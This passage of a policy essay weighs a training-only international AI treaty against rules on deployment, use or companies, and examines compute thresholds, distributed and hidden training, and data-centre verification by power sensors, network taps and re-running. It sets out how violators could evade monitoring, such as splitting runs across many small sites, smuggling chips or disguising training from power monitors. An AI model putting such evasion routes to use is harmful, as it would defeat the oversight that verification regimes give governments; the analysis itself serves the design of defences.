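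Trager and colleagues' plan covers only civilian AI. They expected serious risks to appear there first, since private companies built most of the leading models, and they thought military arms control would be slower. They would limit the common standards to shared risks, especially threats to public safety, and let countries set their own policies on matters such as privacy, where values differ. A state with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it, while a state with leading laboratories could use its own regulator, making it easier to protect industrial secrets.

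Jurisdictional certification weakens the sovereignty argument for a training-only regime, because a treaty can set a minimum standard for deployment and still leave its application to national law. France and Japan could regulate the same product differently as long as both kept, for example, untested models with dangerous biological abilities off the market. The drawback is that the organisation would rely mainly on each state's regulator for information about that state's companies, and a government that wanted to cheat could tell its regulator to ignore violations. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and facilities directly, although he regards the two designs as points on a spectrum.

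The import ban would also be hard to apply. Customs officers can identify a chatbot from an uncertified country, but they would struggle to tell whether a car's engineers had used one. Trager and colleagues recognise that global supply chains can make AI products almost impossible for a regulator to assess if it can't rely on foreign standards, and they see this as a reason for states to pool some of their expertise.

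They agree with much of the technical case for covering only training. They note that training needs far more computation than deployment and that a trained model is hard to contain, so they consider controls before and during training effective. But they conclude that regulation may need to cover both stages. They see deployment as the usual stage for regulating a product, and the risk of theft or misuse as a reason to start earlier as well.

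### Rules for uses or for companies

A more radical alternative would drop the training run as the main object of regulation. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) describes the domestic version of this debate. Supporters of use-based rules say developers should be free to experiment without licences and many technical standards. Supporters of model-based rules reply that it is better to burden a few developers than the many people who want to use their models. The essay finds serious objections to both approaches, and warns that use-based rules can be as onerous as model-based ones, and often much more so.

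Leaving training unregulated does not guarantee light regulation, because a rule on a model applies to one developer, while rules on its uses may apply to every hospital, bank and school that adopts it.

The essay is about domestic policy, but the idea that use matters most also appears in international debates. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that safety comes from how people use AI systems in practice, and that examining a model alone on its server misses a wide range of other risks. Countries already hold separate talks on military AI. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes recent United Nations discussions as a new forum on norms for military uses. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen also concerns use.

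General international law also applies to deployment. According to an article on AI agents in Just Security, states have a duty of due diligence to try to prevent or mitigate harm that agents may cause to other states, and to companies and individuals abroad. The duty applies whether the agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. So even under a training-only treaty, a state would not be entirely free to ignore harm that AI systems on its territory cause in other countries. But a duty to make an effort is vague, and it gives no state the right to inspect another's data centres.

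International rules on use work best as an addition to rules on training. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons makes sense regardless of the size of the training run. But if rules on use replaced rules on training entirely, they would be weak against the danger that most concerns Barnett, because they would allow a catastrophically dangerous model to exist and spread as long as nobody had yet used it for something forbidden. They would also do little to help if the model caused harm without instructions from a user.

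Regulating the company avoids some of these difficulties. A treaty could require each state to supervise any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. The supervision could cover training, security, internal use and release together, so nobody would have to decide where training stops and deployment begins. Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies is somewhat similar, although he presents it as a way to pace development. But company rules would not reach a criminal group running open weights, and a government's own laboratory might not count as a company.

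### The reply on cost and intrusion

Supporters of a training-only regime can reply that each of these additions has drawbacks. Dennis and colleagues themselves call international cooperation "complex and costly", which is why they want to use it sparingly. A broad treaty that the United States or China refuses to sign would control less than a narrow one that both accept.

Verification is most intrusive when it covers inference. Scher and Thiergart point out that to verify whether a deployed model follows its safety case, inspectors would have to know about and monitor all of its inference. A single hidden copy would defeat the check. Inspectors might also be exposed to very sensitive material, since people put medical questions, unpublished code and perhaps military plans into these systems. Technical methods may reduce how much inspectors see, but governments would have to trust those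 methods before they admitted inspectors.

This reply is a strong objection to continuous monitoring of use but a weaker one to approval of releases, where a regulator would make perhaps a few dozen decisions a year and would not need to read anyone's conversations. Foreign approval of a release is also not clearly a greater loss of sovereignty than foreign approval of a training run, which the draft treaty already requires.

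But if the regulator refuses to approve a release, the company still has the weights. It can use the model internally, and a thief can copy it. Belfield accepts that a trained model is intangible, unlike the data centre and power supply behind it. To make a refusal effective, states would need good security around the weights and some way to see what the developer was doing with them, which brings back part of the intrusion that release approval seemed to avoid. A rule that prevented the training run would avoid this problem because there would be no weights to guard.

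Prevention can be intrusive too. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. They had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the draft treaty gives it some support, since it would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s and restrict research. Raising the cap on training would make such measures less necessary, but it would also allow more capable models, whose release and use would then need closer control.

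## Whether large training runs will stay visible

A cap on training requires more intrusive inspections if inspectors must be able to find smaller runs. Nobody could hide today's largest runs for long. But the draft treaty would also ban runs a hundred times smaller, and developers need less computation every year to reach a given level of ability.

### Where the chips are and what inspectors can see

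AI chips are made in very few places, chiefly TSMC's factories, which rely on ASML's machines. Barnett adds that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with each processor, also comes from a handful of suppliers. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factories, so he considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold. He also doubts that a simpler way of making chips will appear soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. China complicates this because Huawei's AI chips come from Chinese factories, and Beijing would have to admit inspectors there too.

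Most AI chips go to large data centres. Barnett reports that relatively few sites hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and that most of the chips are in the United States, although the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

A few runs also account for most of the computation used in training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that in 2023 about 90% of the computation for training notable models went into those using at least a tenth as much as the year's largest run. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, took more than a third of the total. The paper projects that 14 to 16 new models a year will meet that relative threshold through 2028, a number an inspectorate could easily handle.

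Inspectors would have several kinds of evidence. Sales records show who bought chips, though not where the chips went next. Satellite images show construction, cooling equipment and power lines, while electricity data show how much power a building uses. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use. Inspectors can count chips during a site visit, but they have to know which site to visit. Scher and colleagues would therefore add whistleblowers, intelligence work and challenge inspections, in which a state can demand access to a site that its rival has not declared.

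### How small a run can hide

The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, outside monitored sites. The earlier estimate of what 16 chips can do assumed fast 8-bit arithmetic. Many developers train in a 16-bit format instead, in which an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on paper. If the chips achieve 50% of that and never stop, the numbers are:

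- 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second
- 10²² FLOP takes 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes 125 million seconds, or about four years

At a more typical 40% use, the times would be 18 days and five years. Newer chips would not change the result much, because the draft treaty counts chips by their computing power. One unmonitored cluster can therefore reach its approval threshold but can't realistically reach the banned level.

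Larger hidden sites are different. The table below uses the same assumptions, which slightly overstate the performance of large clusters because chips lose some efficiency when thousands of them work together. The third column gives Scher and colleagues' judgements.

| H100s at one site | Power for the chips alone | Could intelligence services find it? | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
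| 16 | 11 kW | With difficulty | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | Uncertain | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | Probably | 2 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Easily | 6 hours | 23 days |

Satellites and power data could do much to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, since a violator would need 10,000 chips in one place for eight months. They couldn't enforce the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a site with 1,000 chips could finish such a run in about three weeks while drawing no more power than 560 households. At that level, a treaty would depend on good records of where every chip is, which are a weaker basis for enforcement than satellite detection.

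### Smuggling and military sites

Chip records do not capture every chip. Barnett points out that smuggled chips leave no formal trail for financial investigators or supply-chain analysts to follow. A government that expects a ban could also stockpile chips beforehand, and one that already has many in military data centres may refuse to let anyone count them.

Even an honest government would have to convince its rival that it has no large hidden stock of chips, and a very small share of the world's chips would be enough for banned training runs. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents, then even if inspectors accounted for 99.9% of them, the remaining 10,000 could complete a banned run every couple of days.

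Barnett suggests that satellite images, power-grid analysis and supply-chain paperwork could give some assurance about military sites without a full inspection. This would work better for one big site than for several small ones. If a state divided those 10,000 chips among ten bases, each base would need only an extra 700 kilowatts, which could easily go unnoticed in its normal consumption.

### Training across many sites

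A cheat could go further and divide a single run among sites that would not look suspicious individually. Developers have traditionally put their chips in one building because the chips must constantly exchange results. In data parallelism, the usual method, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. The groups then combine their changes so that all the copies match again. Kryś and colleagues describe newer algorithms that let the copies train separately for longer between exchanges, often cutting communication by a factor of up to 500.

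The startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research have used such methods to pre-train models of about 10 billion parameters with chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised once every 38 minutes. If each site sent 2 bytes per parameter, it would send 20 gigabytes each time, which takes 160 seconds at one gigabit per second. That is a tolerable delay, about 7% of the 38 minutes. If the sites had synchronised after every step, the connection would have been too slow.

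These models are still small. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the draft's threshold for approval but well below the level it bans, and more than a thousand times below the largest runs. The models also did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though Kryś and colleagues note that the teams mainly wanted to show that such runs were feasible. Large companies have trained bigger models, including GPT-4.5, across several data centres, but those are big sites under one owner, which makes inspectors' work much easier. The research has continued, and Barnett cites 2026 papers on efficient distributed training from frontier companies and smaller groups.

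Low-communication training reduces the need for fast links between sites, but a cheat still needs at least as many chips. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each (1,600 chips in total) could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks if distance did not slow the training, or in a month if it halved the speed. The chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, a large sum for a criminal group but a trivial one for a major government. Each site would use about as much electricity as nine households.

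This would be illegal under the draft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the draft's definition of a cluster already includes any hardware networked to work on a task together. The definition also tries to stop small clusters from joining up by using a connection speed of 25 gigabits per second, which is slower than the links between AI servers. But the internet connection in the example above is 25 times slower than that. If inspectors found one of the hundred sites, its owner could claim to be an ordinary small user.

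The plan would be harder to carry out than the arithmetic suggests, because somebody has to buy 1,600 chips discreetly, rent and staff a hundred premises, and keep everyone quiet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) therefore recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting, along with limits on each cluster's memory and computing power. These countermeasures would probably work better against a company than against a state that can classify the whole project.

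Where rules depend on reports from cloud providers, a developer could also rent compute from several providers and split a run so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Providers might notice the traffic between the parts if they shared information. The same review cites the sceptic Mueller, who holds that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The review itself warns that inspectors could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade if distributed methods continue to scale. Mueller's view seems too strong for the largest models, which need tens of thousands of scarce chips wherever those chips are, but it is closer to the truth for runs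 near 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Falling compute needs

Better algorithms and data make every kind of cheating easier, because they reduce the number of chips a cheat has to hide. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold fall would take between about seven months and two years.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
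|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 20× | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 1.1 years |

A hundredfold fall matters because the draft's two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. Suppose a model needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the day the treaty takes effect. After four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate, someone could train an equally capable model on 16 unmonitored chips in two weeks.

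The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) attributes the figure of 3× to a study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Its own analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least computation. The subjectively weighted average of the slopes is 60× a year, and their median is 16×. The paper forecasts about 20× over the following year, with a wide 80% interval from 2× to 200×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites much lower estimates, a 2025 guess by Amodei of about 4× a year and a finding of about 3× from a study of open models.

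The 60× figure measures catch-up progress, or how quickly developers match an ability that someone else has already achieved. This kind of progress is more relevant to a treaty that freezes the frontier, because anyone violating the treaty would start by catching up with existing models.

However, small clusters may gain less than these rates suggest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public recipes and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than 2× a year.

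One likely reason is that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports this pattern for 2012 to 2023. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP might make it 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Patel and Han's runs were a thousand times smaller than the draft's lower threshold, so they may exaggerate the effect. But if the effect is still substantial at 10²² FLOP, the 16-chip limit would hold for longer than the table implies.

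### The change in 2026

Progress in pre-training appears to have sped up this year. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released an analysis of 13 of them, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The loss can also be expressed as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell about 2% a year until February and has fallen about 14% a year since.

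Whether a FLOP threshold would need revision depends on what caused the recent pace of progress. If OpenAI used far more computation, a cap would have covered the new models and would need no revision. If much of the improvement came from better algorithms and data, a threshold that looked cautious in January would be too high by December. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thinks both contributed because OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent pace may not last.

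The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens, though he still thinks the acceleration is probably real. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR wrote on December 5 that two broader indices of capability show no such break in trend. As a possible explanation, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output.

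The data show how late a regulator might learn of a change, though they don't establish that thresholds now decay seven times faster. The break came in February, and outsiders saw the figures in November. At the fastest rate in the table, the computation needed would fall more than tenfold in those nine months. Treaty members would need to get such data from developers as runs finish and have a quick way to revise the threshold.

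### Too many models above the line

A fixed threshold can also cover more models than regulators can handle. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and 2 above 10²⁶. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (median 81), where both ranges are 90% intervals. The forecast assumes that total AI computation grows about fourfold a year and that developers divide it among large and small models much as they did between 2017 and 2023. It leaves out models that companies never release, so inspectors of training would probably face more. These numbers matter for thresholds that trigger reports or tests, but less for a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would prevent nearly all of these models if it worked.

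Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a critical essay from 2024, argues that a fixed compute threshold gradually burdens small companies as computation gets cheaper. But if regulators raise the threshold, the essay says, they miss small models that have become as capable as the large ones they meant to regulate.

Kumar and Manning's count of 14 to 16 models a year suggests a compromise in which the threshold is one-tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. This would keep the inspectors' workload fairly steady, but the threshold would rise with the frontier. The computation used for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the threshold would rise 64- to 125-fold in three years, even as the computation needed for any particular dangerous ability fell.

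A rising threshold is easier to defend if the aim is early warning. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue that the biggest investors usually reach new abilities first, because better algorithms help them too. Governments that watch the largest runs would therefore learn about most dangers before the abilities spread, and the leading developers could use their stronger models for defence. There are exceptions such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help in developing biological weapons. Under a strict cap, though, the strongest legal models would stop improving while hidden developers caught up, and defenders would lose their lead.

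### The price of keeping training visible

The most obvious response to falling compute needs is to lower the thresholds. To offset a tenfold gain in efficiency, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one or two chips. Two H100s cost about $60,000 in 2025, so inspectors would have to keep track of single machines in university departments and small firms. The limits on training would also have to fall, which would outlaw or delay some harmless models. Barnett accepts that the thresholds can't keep falling forever, because controls on computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

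A limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters would affect fewer people. Data parallelism requires every site to hold a full copy of the model, and a common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, enough to train a model of about 80 billion parameters, before counting the memory for intermediate results. A limit of 320 gigabytes would reduce that to 20 billion, no matter how many sites took part. A developer evading the limit could split each copy of the model across several sites, but the sites would then have to exchange data much more often. Kryś and colleagues say it is still unclear whether developers can make similar savings in communication when a copy is split this way.

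Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough to deal with distributed training. But it would also affect people who only want to use a model. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, so a law firm running one on its own machines, perhaps to keep clients' files private, would exceed the limit and have to accept monitoring.

Governments could also ask internet providers to look for traffic from a distributed run. This would involve monitoring a lot of innocent traffic, and Barnett admits that competent adversaries might evade detection, for instance by synchronising less often. For new chips, he proposes a tamper-resistant mechanism that must confirm the chip's location before the chip will work. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres. Many buyers would then depend on a cloud company, and neither measure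 would help find chips sold earlier.

A different approach would replace the FLOP threshold with a limit on what training achieves. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Such limits would automatically account for better algorithms, which a FLOP threshold does not. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Inspectors also can't calculate it from chips or electricity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but think a company could game the measure, so competent auditors might have to read its training code and data. Such audits could work for companies that have agreed to cooperate, but they would not help find a hidden cluster.

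Larsen and colleagues also warn that a limit on pre-training alone would let unused algorithmic progress accumulate. If somebody leaked or stole it, or one company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump. They would therefore limit algorithmic progress as well, as the draft treaty would by restricting research. Of these measures, research restrictions address the decay of thresholds most directly, but they are also the most intrusive. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes more than 20 ways to verify them, including international search warrants and reviews of training code. Automated reviews could protect some privacy by involving a human only when necessary, and whistleblower protection would be cheap and easy to introduce.

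The restrictions would have to be broad. If Patel and Han are right that most of the gains in pre-training come from data, a rule aimed at algorithms would miss much of the progress. Officials would also have to control how people collect and filter text, which many harmless projects do. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves, a shift Amodei thinks has already begun.

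## Whether training can still be told apart from use

Inside a single chip, the difference between training and use is still clear, because only training changes a model's weights. But a training-only treaty also requires inspectors to recognise the difference from outside the chip, and lawyers to say which computation counts towards a limit. Both tasks were easier when pre-training made up nearly all the computation that went into a model.

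### Where the line blurs

Much of reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to write many attempts at a task before its weights change. By the earlier rules of thumb, writing a token takes 2 × N FLOP and learning from it takes 6 × N. If the developer trains once on every attempt, writing takes up 25% of the computation. If it trains on only the best attempt in ten, writing takes 20 × N FLOP for every 6 × N of learning, and the share rises to 77%. The chips would then spend most of the run doing the same kind of work as chips that serve customers.

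Developers can also generate a model's reinforcement learning attempts in a different building from the one where they update its weights, which weakens one of the simpler checks. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the outside connection of a group of, say, 128 chips so that it can carry text but not gradients, the weight adjustments that chips exchange during training. Such a group could not take part efficiently in a large pre-training run, but it could still write attempts for reinforcement learning and send them out as text. The group would need the new weights after each round, and a one-terabyte model takes over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, so the restriction would slow reinforcement learning but not necessarily prevent it.

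In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute, and writers from Google DeepMind published figures on the shift. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training computation. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took a fifth as much computation as pre-training the base model. Epoch AI guessed that the figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was less than 10%. But the computation spent on reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would go from 10% of pre-training to matching it in four to seven months. Developers have a limited number of chips, so growth that fast can't have lasted long, but the 2025 shares are still a poor guide to December 2026. They also exclude the computation used for customer inference, which for a popular model can match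 that of the whole training run within weeks.

This later training can add a lot of ability for its size. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also compares GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it, and reports scores of 48% and 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Part of that gain came from training, and part came from letting o1 think for longer when it answers, which a limit on training would not affect.

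Barnett accepts that longer inference could make monitoring necessary, but hopes that dangerous amounts of it would need large clusters, which inspectors would be watching anyway. At 10% of its theoretical speed, the unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could produce about 8,000 tokens a second from the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. If a hard problem takes 100,000 tokens, the cluster could work through nearly 7,000 problems a day. Whether that is dangerous depends on the model and the problems.

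Developers can also improve a product without changing the model's weights, by connecting the model to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Using one model can also be part of training another. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Many rules count only the student's training run, although it needs so little computation because of the teacher's answers. If the student's developer gets those answers through an ordinary paid account, the requests look like heavy use by a customer to the teacher's owner.

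A developer's use of its own models for AI research is the hardest case for a training-only treaty. A model that writes code for its successor, designs experiments or filters training data is only running inference. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress. The draft treaty would restrict research to prevent such progress. Research made sense as a separate category when people did it, but if models do it, officials can enforce the restriction only by finding out what people ask the models to do, which makes it a rule on use.

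### Three definitions and one model

A hypothetical assistant with 100 billion parameters existed before the treaty. Every week its developer selects 10 billion tokens of users' conversations and trains the model on them, which takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The assistant also writes 7 trillion tokens a week for its users, which uses 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty, like the draft, forbids post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Whether the developer breaks this limit depends on what counts as training.

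A treaty could count each run separately, which is how Barnett describes the draft's limits. It could instead add up all the computation that has changed the model's weights, roughly as the Biden administration's executive order did by summing pre-training and post-training. It could also add the inference that produced the training data, and the EU's AI Act is closest to this approach. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, quotes the Act's test as the "cumulative compute used for" training, and Epoch AI reads the Act as including the generation of synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for another model to learn from.

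| What counts | FLOP counted per week | When the total passes 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 6 × 10²¹, starting again from zero | Never |
| All weight changes since the treaty began | 6 × 10²¹ | Week 17 |
| Weight changes and the inference behind the selected conversations | 8 × 10²¹ | Week 13 |
| Weight changes and all inference for users | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | After about 12 hours |

Counting each run separately is a simple rule, but it is easy to get around. The assistant would receive 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP of further training in a year, three times the limit, without any single update reaching even the 10²² FLOP at which the draft requires a report. Treating repeated updates to one model as a single run would close this gap, but it amounts to adding up all the weight changes.

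Adding them up requires a reliable history of every model. Lawyers would have to decide whether the count starts again when a developer distils the model into a new one. The developer in the example would also have to stop all updates after four months, including safety fixes, unless the treaty made an exception.

Including inference raises the question of purpose. The assistant wrote its replies to help users, and the developer decided only later to train on some of them, so the legal status of the same computation would change after the fact. The same principle applies in the last two rows of the table, which differ by three months. Caputo thinks the Act's wording would have to be read very broadly to cover what makes reasoning models capable.

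Adding up weight changes is probably the best of the three definitions, since weight changes leave physical traces and developers can keep dated copies of the weights. But none of the three would count any training if the developer instead stored lessons from the conversations as notes for the model to read before it answers, even though the assistant could still improve every week.

### How inspectors could check a data centre

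The fullest account of the methods is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. Besides finding hidden sites, inspectors have to confirm that declared jobs are what the operator says they are, and that the declared chips are doing nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job if fully developed. At one data centre they might work together like this:

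1. The operator declares every large job, including the model, data and code. It submits these to secured computers, so that a rival government doesn't see them.
2. The AI chips keep their own records. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate saying which code and data produced each result.
3. Devices on the network cables, called taps, record a sample of the data that chips exchange. Inspectors compare it with what the declared jobs should have sent.
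4. Inspectors pick random pieces of the declared jobs and run them again on a small cluster that both governments have helped to secure. The results should closely match the operator's.
5. Sensors measure the chips' power use. If the declared jobs explain only 80% of it, the chips may be doing something else as well.
6. Inspectors interview staff, whistleblowers have a protected way to report violations, and intelligence agencies look for evidence that the operator has not offered.

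Baker and colleagues call the attempt to explain all of a site's computation "compute accounting". This accounting has to be very precise to enforce the draft treaty. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed performs about 10²⁶ FLOP a month. If inspectors can't explain 1% of that, the unexplained 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for a banned training run. An unexplained 0.1% would reach the limit on post-training.

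Random re-running can be that precise for declared jobs. If a fraction p of the operator's records are false, and inspectors can recognise a false record when they re-run it, k random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, that is 96%. But an undeclared job has no declaration to check, so inspectors need the taps and sensors to find it. Baker and colleagues expect such external devices to suit agreements that can tolerate a small unexplained share. They designed their layers for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas 1,000 H100s running at the same 40% can reach the draft's cap in about a month.

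Their 2025 assessment of the layers was mixed:

| Layer | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Clearest view of the code and data | Existing features are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Could be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Power and other physical sensors, combined with re-running | Could be added to existing chips | Limited precision, and operators may be able to fake some evidence |
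| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Staff may stay loyal to the violator |
| Staff interviews | Could start soon | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Works without the operator's cooperation | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Inspectors can't count on a software update to repair the chips, because some flaws are in the hardware. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The last three layers need little new technology and work because it is hard to keep many people quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. That protection weakens as AI takes over more of the research, because a violator would need fewer people.

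### What the experiments have shown

Power measurement has made the most visible progress this year. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 17 open models in training and inference, along with 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of data, their software told the three groups apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because the processor's power draw dips when the chip updates the weights, a step limited by memory speed. Attempts to disguise training made it harder to detect, though improved software recovered most of the loss.

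These tests covered several kinds of fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, but not reinforcement learning. This gap is important because in reinforcement learning a chip may spend a long time generating attempts at a task before any update occurs. If other chips make the updates, the chip generating the attempts may never show the telltale dip.

A second approach flags any activity that differs from permitted work, without trying to recognise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of one H200 during permitted work (processing prompts, generating replies and sitting idle), then monitored it for departures from that pattern. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

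This is impressive for one chip and a very small model, but a real site is much larger. At the same error rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large run uses thousands of chips at once. The initial recording also has to include every permitted activity and no training. The monitor can sound almost constantly whenever the chip does a permitted activity that was left out, and it can miss later training if the operator trained a model during the recording.

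Inspectors would rather meter a whole building's power than put a probe on every chip. In an ordinary large training run, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so their combined power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated data, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute readings. However, anything else with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. The simulations also didn't include reinforcement learning, which may have no steady rhythm while the model is generating text.

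The evidence that outsiders can check a computation by re-running it is stronger for inference than for training. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt, partly because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. *DiFR* (2025) found that outsiders could verify inference despite such differences, and called this "practically achievable". It did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up replies in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check. For training, Baker and colleagues worry that an operator could fabricate records of a run that never took place, and they list tests for this among the unsolved problems.

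Network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for a device that computes a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the data, and inspectors keep the fingerprints so that if they later ask for part of the data, they can check whether the operator has altered it. The device should make it very hard to get a secretly trained model out through the monitored cables, though it would not directly prevent the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

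The hardware firm Amodo is trying to combine some of these pieces in a pilot that is still under construction. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, says the pilot uses network taps and DiFR's method on a single rack of H200s. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, described the people doing such work as a small group of engineers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, gives a fairly optimistic assessment that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on both development and deployment in data centres within a few years. They would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust.

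### What the rule covers and what inspectors must see

What a rule forbids or requires can be very different from what inspectors have to observe before they can trust that everyone is complying. Advocates of a training-only regime often treat the two as the same.

Under a training-only treaty, nothing a company does for its customers could be a violation. Inspectors would still need access to its inference sites, as they would to the hospital in the earlier example, because the same chips could train a model. Kimpson's method, for example, begins with a recording of the operator's own chips running inference.

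A rule that covers only development lets inspectors look less closely. Baker and colleagues explain that inspectors need to know how much computation goes to development and how much to everything else. Inspectors can then examine the development jobs in detail without examining the content of the inference jobs. The table extends their reasoning to four possible rules.

| Rule | What inspectors must establish |
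|---|---|
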